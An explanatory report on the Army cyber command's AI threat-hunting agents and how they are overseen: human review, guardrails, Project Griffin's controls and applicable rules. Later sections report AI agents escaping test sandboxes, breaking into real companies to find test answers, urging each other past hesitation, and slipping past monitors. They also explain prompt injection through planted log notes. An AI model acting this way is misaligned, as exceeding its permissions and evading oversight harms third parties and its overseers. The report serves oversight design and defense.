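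Human analysts on a Cyber Protection Team have to ask the local administrators to disconnect a server, so an agent that could disconnect one on its own would have more authority than the soldiers whose work it copies.

The August rule fully holds only if people also check what the agents dismiss. If an agent decides that a strange login is harmless and nobody looks at it again, the agent has in effect accepted the risk that the login was an intruder's. Eubank has said that people check the agents' work, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether this includes dismissed cases.

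### How the command sets the limits

Eubank said he and other leaders meet every day to decide on guardrails, the limits on what the agents may do. For each risk, they ask whether a human has to be responsible for it or an agent could be.

According to Ceder, a governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. The command already had an AI board in 2025, but it is unclear whether the two are the same. The published accounts don't name the board's members or describe the evidence it asks for. Presumably, the board makes the larger decisions and leaves details to the daily meetings.

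Every team of agents checks in with a human team each day. "The humans are checking their work", Eubank said in October, and they retrain the agents if necessary (MeriTalk, 2026). TechRadar reports that staff review an agent's work before giving it another assignment.

The command plans to loosen the limits as the agents prove reliable. "How do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" Eubank asked in October. He said that none of the agents had strayed so far, The Vanguard USA reported. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the agents would behave with more permissions, because supervision and tight limits have given them few opportunities to stray.

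By the arithmetic used earlier for qualification tests, the board would need about 3,000 reviewed cases in a row without a serious mistake to be 95% confident that an agent makes one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. A group of agents that handles 20 cases a day would take five months to reach that number. If all 17 groups did the same task with identical agents, together they would take nine days.

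Retraining makes this harder, because the count should start again after any significant change. If the command improves an agent every week, the agent can't easily build up a record. The command could freeze a version that works well and give it more freedom as it builds up a good record, while the team improves a copy.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

Officials use several phrases for human oversight interchangeably. In August Eubank said humans were "in and on the loop". In an October talk he said all work had a human in the loop, and also described daily check-ins.

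The terms come from the debate about weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only targets that a person has selected, according to Congressional Research Service (2026). With a human on the loop, the weapon selects its own targets, but a person monitors it and can stop it. Neither term covers a person who checks the results the next day. For the helicopter-parts server, the differences look like this:

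| Form of oversight | What the agent does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Asks to disconnect the server and waits for an answer | The intruder can keep working in the meantime |
| Watching with power to stop | Announces that it will disconnect the server, then does so unless someone objects | The person has to notice in time |
| Review afterwards | Disconnects the server and records why | The review can't recover the lost orders |

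A daily check-in counts as approval only if the agent waits for it before acting. This hardly matters for agents that just search records and write reports, because a search normally changes nothing on the network and a person can read the report before anybody acts on it. If most of the command's agents work this way, Eubank could reasonably say the daily check-ins keep a human in the loop. That would no longer be accurate if an agent could disconnect a server between check-ins.

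### How many people oversight takes

The earlier cost example assumed 20 investigations a day for each of the 17 groups and 15 minutes per review, which required 11 reviewers on duty every day. Because the agents work every day and people don't, the command would need a staff of 18 reviewers, about one for each group, if each worked 220 eight-hour days a year and did nothing else.

| Findings per group per day | Minutes per review | Hours of review per day | Reviewers needed |
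|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 21 | 5 |
| 20 | 15 | 85 | 18 |
| 20 | 60 | 340 | 71 |
| 200 | 15 | 850 | 177 |
| 200 | 2 | 113 | 24 |

The table's inputs are all assumptions, since the command has not published how many findings its agents produce. The table still shows that reviewing every finding is practical only while the agents produce few of them. If they produced ten times as many, the command would need ten times as many reviewers, or reviewers would have to spend about 90 seconds on each finding instead of 15 minutes. Shortening the reviews is easier to arrange, and the command could still say that a human approves everything.

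These averages also don't show how slow review could be during an attack. Suppose the 18 reviewers work in shifts around the clock, with three or four on duty at any time. If an attack produces a day's 340 findings in an hour, the reviewers would need about a day to get through them. They can deal with the most urgent findings first, but they have to identify those before reading them all.

Watching takes even more people. Having one person watch each group around the clock would require a staff of 85. If each person watched up to four groups, a staff of 25 would be enough, but they might not be able to follow what was happening. At one step per group every ten seconds, a person watching four groups would have two and a half seconds per step.

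Reviewing a sample afterwards takes much less work. Two people could check a tenth of the 340 daily findings. If 1% of findings were wrong, the agents would make three or four mistakes a day, and the sample would include about one every three days. The reviewers could estimate the error rate after a few months, but they would miss most of the mistakes.

These figures exclude the cases that agents dismiss. If each group dismissed 100 events for every finding it reported, the groups would dismiss 34,000 events a day. Checking 1% of those, at 15 minutes each, would double the reviewers' workload.

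### How well people catch mistakes

Adding reviewers helps only if they notice when an agent is wrong. Analysts in the phishing trial were less critical when the agent called an email harmless. If the command's analysts behave the same way during a hunt, their checks will be weakest where an agent has overlooked an intruder.

Dotterrer and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute cite a 2025 study that found too much explanation from an agent could overload people in high-risk work. They also cite a 2024 study in which explanations worked best when they included the system's confidence level. A short report that identifies the weakest piece of evidence may therefore be easier to check than a complete account of the agent's reasoning.

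Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 had similar concerns about AI that recommends military targets. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Her testimony was about weapons, but a cyber analyst reviewing each finding in 90 seconds would be in much the same position.

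If 5% of the 340 daily findings are wrong, reviewers who catch 90% of the 17 mistakes let about two through each day, while reviewers who catch half let through eight or nine. Better agents could make the reviewers less alert, because mistakes would be rarer. If only one finding in 1,000 were wrong, the reviewer for a single group would see a mistake about once every 50 days.

The command could measure this by planting known mistakes among the real findings and counting how many its reviewers catch, much as airports test screeners with images of fake weapons. The governance board would learn how much protection "a human in the loop" provides and when reviewers had become too rushed.

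### More freedom in wartime

After the April wargame, Eubank told his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", a scale of how much risk the command would let agents take in different circumstances. Pugh suggested that human involvement might depend on the situation, Breaking Defense reported. In a conflict with many simultaneous attacks, he said, "perhaps there's a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime".

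Neither described the levels on the scale. A simple version might let agents only recommend actions in peacetime. In a crisis they could disconnect individual laptops, and in a war they could disconnect most servers, but never those on a protected list.

There is a good argument for such a scale. When attackers move faster, an infected server can do more damage before a human decides what to do. This raises *H* in the earlier formula, so it makes sense to disconnect the server on weaker evidence. But *C* can rise too, because a day without helicopter parts, which is an inconvenience during training, could lead to deaths during a battle. If both double, the threshold stays the same. War is therefore a better reason to let agents act alone on ordinary office laptops than on the systems soldiers depend on most.

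The agents would also get their greatest freedom in wartime with little experience of using it, because a person would have approved every case in their peacetime record. The command could reduce this problem by regularly running the wartime settings on a copy of the network while its red team attacks. It would also have to decide in advance who may give the agents more freedom and what would cause that freedom to be reduced again.

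Novotny, US Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios that the command was testing different levels of human oversight but "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". That still allows anything from human approval of every step to one person watching many agents.

### Project Griffin's written controls

Task Force Lexington has not published its guardrails, but the requirements for Project Griffin are an example of written controls. The Army is buying Griffin's agents from companies, and Task Force Secure, another part of Eubank's command, will operate them.

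DefenseScoop reports that the system will act through security tools already on the network, such as Microsoft Defender. The solicitation calls for seven kinds of action for now. It also calls for confidence thresholds for each level of response, a "master kill switch" for pending actions at the higher levels, an undo function and an audit trail.

The thresholds are a practical form of the *C*/*H* calculation. A mistaken ten-minute firewall block does little harm, so the Army could allow one at fairly low confidence. Patching a busy server can break the software on it, so it should require much higher confidence. However, a threshold works only if the system's confidence is accurate. When it reports 90% confidence in 200 cases, about 180 should turn out to be real attacks. The alarm-sorting agents that relied on empty searches gave poor confidence estimates.

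A kill switch that stops "pending" actions is useful only for actions that include a delay. If the system blocks an address in a tenth of a second, nobody can intervene in time. The Army could add a 30-second delay before the most disruptive actions. This would give an attacker 30 more seconds, but the person watching would have time to object.

Undoing an action can carry its own risks. Removing a patch that broke a program, for example, also reopens the flaw the patch had closed. Without the audit trail, the Army couldn't check whether the thresholds were right, although the trail prevents nothing by itself.

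The Project Griffin solicitation was open for a week in late August, and the Army cut the field to ten companies before choosing two. The two are Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology services company, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. Their pilots are worth a combined $2.6 million. The Army probably announced the awards on Friday, 16 October, since Pugh had given that date in advance and the announcement came on a Friday. Amazon Web Services had advised the Army at the April wargame.

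The awards don't settle how independent the agents will be. Pugh said in August that the agents would respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future even autonomously", and acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions, according to AFCEA. In October he described agents responding within limits set by a human operator, which could mean the operator approving each action or giving general permission in advance. Eubank said the main question might be whether people were ready to let an agent act at all.

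Pugh also wants agents that lure attackers to decoys, where the attackers would waste their tokens. This might be a good early task for agents working alone, because sending a harmless visitor to a decoy by mistake would usually do less damage than disconnecting a server.

### Which rules apply

The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, does not cover these agents, at least in its 2023 version. The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But it exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". It separately exempts systems that are not weapons, so both exemptions would apply to an agent that only hunts for intruders.

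That exemption may have changed. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. On 16 September Military Times still described the 2023 directive as the rule in force, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update that is not easy to find. CSIS argues that the new version should treat the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That change would not cover cyber agents unless the Pentagon also removed their exemption.

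Other rules apply more directly, and the most specific covers the developer agents. Since 8 September, the Pentagon has treated AI-written code as "unverified input" and required people to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. For this one role, written rules require approval before the code goes into use, so the command could not drop that step simply because an agent had done well.

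The Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026) took effect on 15 July. It requires cyber weapons and related tools, including those the military builds itself, to be tested before operational use. It seems most likely to apply to agents that attack or prepare attacks. Whether it also covers an agent that searches the Army's own logs depends on how broadly officials interpret "enabling capabilities". In an emergency, a combatant commander can waive some of the test requirements but never all of them. A similar minimum of testing would be a sensible part of the risk continuum.

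The June memorandum also makes commanders accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties when they use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* requires this accountability to keep pace with the technology. This accountability is relevant to defensive agents because they search records of what soldiers and civilian employees do on their computers.

The Pentagon's general principles for responsible AI are weaker because they come from a 2021 memo rather than a binding instruction. For an October report, GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).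 The office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 is a small sample, but the survey suggests that the command can't expect much outside help with monitoring.

Novotny is less worried about gaps in the rules. He told Axios that existing military rules already cover the risk of hitting hospitals or schools in a cyberattack. Those rules forbid certain actions, but they don't set limits on how many findings one reviewer may handle or how long an agent must work without a mistake before it may act alone. Eubank's command seems to set those limits largely on its own for the agents that hunt intruders.

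The command also has a separate offensive program called ECHOTRIBBLE, a planned platform for agents that would find and "neutralize" targets on adversaries' computer systems. Biddle (2026) described it in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, based on documents sent to potential contractors. No published source connects ECHOTRIBBLE to Task Force Lexington.

### The "control deficit"

Dotterrer and colleagues argue that the military has a "control deficit", a growing gap between what agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly. They say the causes reinforce each other. Agents are unreliable and hard to understand, so operators don't trust them. Without trust, units delay using them, and policymakers don't get the experience they need to write good rules. Meanwhile, adversaries adopt the same technology, which pressures the military to deploy its agents before anyone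 has solved these problems.

The paper notes that agents lose their speed advantage if people verify every action, but errors build up unnoticed if people check too rarely. It suggests that agents should ask for help when they are unsure. In the example above, letting agents handle the clearest 90% of findings alone would cut the number of reviewers from 18 to two, but this would be safe only if the agents' confident findings were nearly always right.

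Pugh took a different view in October, though he was responding to general worries about AI, not to the paper. "We can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears", he said, arguing that attackers would use it whatever rules the United States adopted. This is a strong argument for giving defenders agents but a weaker one for reducing supervision, because an enemy's use of AI doesn't make an Army agent any less likely to disconnect the wrong server.

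The two positions partly agree. The paper warns that delay gives adversaries an advantage, and it doesn't call for a halt. Its case rests on the judgment of four researchers who reviewed the literature and consulted other experts, so it can't show how large the deficit is at any particular command. Eubank's gradual approach could help reduce the deficit, because supervised work produces the experience that the paper says policymakers lack. For that to happen, the command would have to record how often its agents and reviewers are wrong and share the results with policymakers.

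## How the agents could fail or be attacked

An agent can make a mistake, such as missing an intruder. It can also do something nobody authorized to finish its task. Or an enemy can turn it against the Army by planting text in the data it reads or by stealing its access to the network. Checking the agents' reports helps most with mistakes, but it may not reveal that an agent reached a correct answer by breaking into a server it had no permission to read.

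### Honest mistakes

Suppose an intruder copies files on an Army server in Germany one night in July and immediately sends them to an outside address. The server records local time, while the traffic sensor records Greenwich time. A data engineer agent converts both sets of records to the same time zone, but it uses the winter difference of one hour instead of the summer difference of two. The copying and the transfer then appear to be an hour apart, so the host analyst and network analyst agents find no match, even though they reason correctly from the data they were given.

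*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes risks including errors that spread in this way. Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US civilian cyber defense agency, and their counterparts in Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In one example, an agent invents a result and later agents accept it as true.

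The agencies recommend confirming important results against more than one source. For the time error, the team could create a harmless test event that both sensors record at the same moment. If the two recorded times don't match after conversion, the conversion is wrong. A second agent built on the same model would be a weaker check.

An agent with permission to act could also do damage by mistaking normal activity for an attack. When a battalion arrives at a new base, several hundred soldiers may log in from an unfamiliar address within an hour. An agent might misidentify these logins as an intruder using stolen passwords, lock every account, and cut the battalion off from its orders and maps.

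The agencies advise that an uncertain agent should stop and ask a person, and that organizations should classify actions by their likely impact and how easy they are to reverse. Limiting how many accounts an agent can lock without approval would also help. With a limit of ten an hour, the battalion would keep working while somebody phoned the base. The limit would also slow the response to a real mass theft of passwords, so an attempt to lock an eleventh account should alert a person immediately.

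No published account describes the task force's defensive agents locking or disconnecting anything. For now, a missed intruder seems the more likely harm.

### Agents that exceed their orders

An agent may take an unauthorized step because it helps with the task. In an example from the allied guidance, an agent told to maximize a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts. On a military network, a host analyst agent that lacks permission to read a clinic's server might find an administrator's password in an old file and use it to complete a search. Even if the search exposed a real intruder, the agent would have accessed medical records without permission.

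OpenAI's agents exceeded their orders on a much larger scale in July 2026. The company was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

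The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They copied some private test data to a public page. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and gained full control of part of OpenAI's research network. In July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four online services. The company found no effect on its own customers' data.

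Impossible tasks were an important cause. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many agents tried increasingly risky methods instead of giving up.

A threat hunt could create similar pressure. If the network has no intruder, an agent that has learned to treat finding one as the only success might search beyond its permissions. The task force could reduce this risk by grading a well-documented "nothing found" as a success.

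The agents also influenced each other. OpenAI had intended them to work separately, but they used a shared internal system to exchange messages. One agent paused because its next step could harm a real company. It went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part.

This matters for a Cyber Protection Team of agents, because its members would constantly have to act on each other's findings. A message from another agent should never count as permission, and the harness can enforce this by accepting approvals only from an authorized person's account.

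OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during hacking exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

One Claude model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data. Another published a harmful software package that 15 real systems downloaded, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. A third broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company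 says*.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents more to the test setup than to the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. In a recreation of one such exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so they might behave differently on a real network. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

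In another case, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). ASPI (2026), an Australian policy institute, reports that OpenAI apologized for unauthorized access in a breach involving Australian Medicare statistics and for its delay in notifying the authorities. The Australian government plans to make AI companies report incidents with rogue agents to the affected organization and the Australian Signals Directorate.

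Both companies tightened their controls. OpenAI deactivated the research model most responsible for the Hugging Face breach and isolated its test environments more strictly. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorized instructions.

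Anthropic secured its test environments, expanded its monitoring, and set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without safeguards. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported in October that the company had also cut off live web access for internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions.

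These incidents are weak evidence of how an Army agent that only reads login records would behave, because the companies had asked their models to hack and had removed safeguards that customers normally get. OpenAI later found that its ordinary harness and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure in the same kind of test. The incidents are more relevant to the agentic red team and the exploitation analyst agents, which may also need models with fewer safeguards.

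### Planted instructions and stolen access

A language model receives both its instructions and the data it examines as text, so it may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file it was only meant to examine. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection. An intruder on an Army network could add a note to a log claiming that administrators had approved a malicious program, and a host analyst agent might then leave the program out of its report. An agent that could disconnect computers might do more damage, for example by disconnecting a healthy supply server that planted text had described as infected.

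Threat-hunting agents are especially exposed. An email assistant could ignore messages from strangers, but a hunter has to read what strangers leave behind.

An attack that rarely works can still succeed if the intruder can repeat it. Suppose each planted message has a 1% chance of misleading an agent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 messages works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the team cuts the success rate per message to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 10%.

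These rates are invented. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because an agent that ignores one message will probably ignore an exact copy. More messages also give defenders more chances to notice the intruder. The command has not published a rate for its own agents. Its red team could measure one by hiding such messages in the sandbox and varying the wording.

The allied agencies recommend filters for malicious instructions, but warn that controlling what an agent reads only partly reduces the risk. Limiting what it can do is more dependable. In one of their examples, someone without administrator rights asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to delete the logs. Without that permission, it could not delete them, however persuasive the request was.

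An intruder could steal the digital keys that agents use to log in to databases and security tools, without having to mislead the model. Suppose all 17 agentic mission elements shared one key that could read the records of every Army base. Anyone who stole it could learn a great deal about the whole network, and the theft would look like ordinary agent activity in the logs. If each agent had its own key that worked at one base for an hour, a thief would get much less, and investigators could see which key the thief had used.

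Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's defensive cyber programs, raised this danger in August when he described Project Griffin to companies. He asked for help adding agents without enlarging the Army's attack surface, the set of points an enemy can attack. According to DefenseScoop, he said that if adversaries attack vulnerable agents, "now we're exposed". Sok called the Hugging Face breach a "reality check" because those agents did so much harm without anyone intending it.

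His warning applies to Task Force Lexington too, because each agent adds keys, tools and stored examples that the command has to protect. The added risk may be justified if the agents find enough intruders, but the command has not published figures on either the risk or the number of intruders found.

### How the command compares with the allied guidance

The allied guidance came out on 30 April 2026, the same month the command formed the task force. The NSA (2026) says it covers critical infrastructure "including the defense sector". The guidance is not binding, but it is a useful standard for comparison.

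| Advice from the agencies | What the command has said | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent only the permissions its task requires | Agents have narrow roles and a "tight framework" | The actual permissions |
| Give each agent a separate identity, with keys that expire | Each agent has a work role and a qualification record | Whether agents have their own accounts and keys |
| Log and monitor everything agents do, and stop them from changing the logs | People check the agents' work | What the logs contain and who can change them |
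| Give agents more access and independence gradually | Agents start in a sandbox, and their limits loosen as they learn | The evidence needed for each step |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | A human is in the loop for all work | Which actions count as high-impact |
| Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Agents hunt for intruders and have roles in attack | Whether the command considered this advice |

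The command's plan to loosen its guardrails step by step fits well with the advice on gradual adoption. Eubank said in October that people write those guardrails from their years of experience running, defending and attacking networks, according to DefenseScoop.

The most important gap in the public record is whether each agent has its own identity. Two host analyst agents with the same work role could share a key. The command may well give each agent its own key, since this is ordinary security practice, but nobody has said so publicly. Project Griffin requires an audit trail, but that does not show what Task Force Lexington records.

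The advice to avoid sensitive tasks conflicts most clearly with the command's work. Drafting a routine report may be low-risk, but a hunt requires access to records that would be valuable to an enemy. The command probably knows about the guidance, because Gen. Rudd, who heads US Cyber Command, also leads the NSA, which helped write it.

A later statement from Australia is easier to reconcile with the command's plans. Three days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and recommended starting with lower-risk uses and expanding from there. By that standard, hunting with read-only access could be a reasonable later step if the command had first tested the agents on less sensitive work.

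### What "none have strayed" means

Eubank said in October that none of the agents "have strayed to this point." That depends on what counts as straying, which he did not define in the published accounts. A sensible definition would include using an account or tool without permission, contacting a system outside the assigned network, continuing after an order to stop, and giving a false report of completed work. It would not include an honest mistake, such as the time error in the German example.

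The definition should also include failed attempts. If an agent requests records from a forbidden server and the harness blocks the request, the network is safe, but the agent has still tried to exceed its orders. Eubank may have counted only agents that succeeded. The number of blocked requests would be more informative, although some would come from harmless errors, such as a mistyped server name.

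If an agent did something it shouldn't, the analysts who check its work each day would see a strange result, but they might miss an improper step that led to a good result. Somebody reading the harness's log should find that step, as should software that compares each action with the agent's permissions. The network's other defenders might also notice the agent's account somewhere it didn't belong.

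The AI companies' experience shows how easily people can miss or misjudge such signs. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm that responders traced to the agents' message board, but on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI did not begin stopping the test runs until 19 July.

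Two of the three organizations in Anthropic's first report had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Anthropic's first search of its records also missed the fourth case. In later tests, one type of automated monitor failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Software that only compares actions with permissions would not have this weakness, since it does not use the model's explanations.

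Eubank's statement is therefore good evidence that he knew of no agent that had strayed, but weaker evidence that none had. He may well be right, because a narrow agent has few tools to misuse and its normal behavior is easy to describe, so an unusual request should stand out. People also check the agents daily, which gives the command a better chance of noticing trouble than a company that lets thousands of test runs go unwatched.

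An agent's clean record under tight limits is still weak evidence of how it would behave with wider access. OpenAI's 100-fold difference came from changing the harness and instructions around a model, so an agent's record should start over when the Army loosens its guardrails, just as it should after retraining.

A few months without a failure also can't rule out rare ones. Of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed, six broke into real organizations, or about one in 23,500. If the Army's agents failed at that rate during the 340 daily investigations assumed earlier, they would fail about once every 69 days, but would still have a 42% chance of going 60 days without a failure. Those runs were hacking exercises, which are too different from Army investigations for this to be a forecast, but a short trial could miss any rare failure in the same way.

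The command could learn more by giving its agents chances to break the rules. In the sandbox, it could leave a password for a forbidden server where an agent will find it, then assign a hunt that the agent can't complete without that server. A good agent would report that it couldn't finish. Anthropic has added a similar test, an exercise with no permitted solution, to its pre-release checks.

The allied agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, so the command should also place a few decoy passwords on the real network. Any use of one would alert defenders, whether by an agent acting outside its assigned task or by an intruder.
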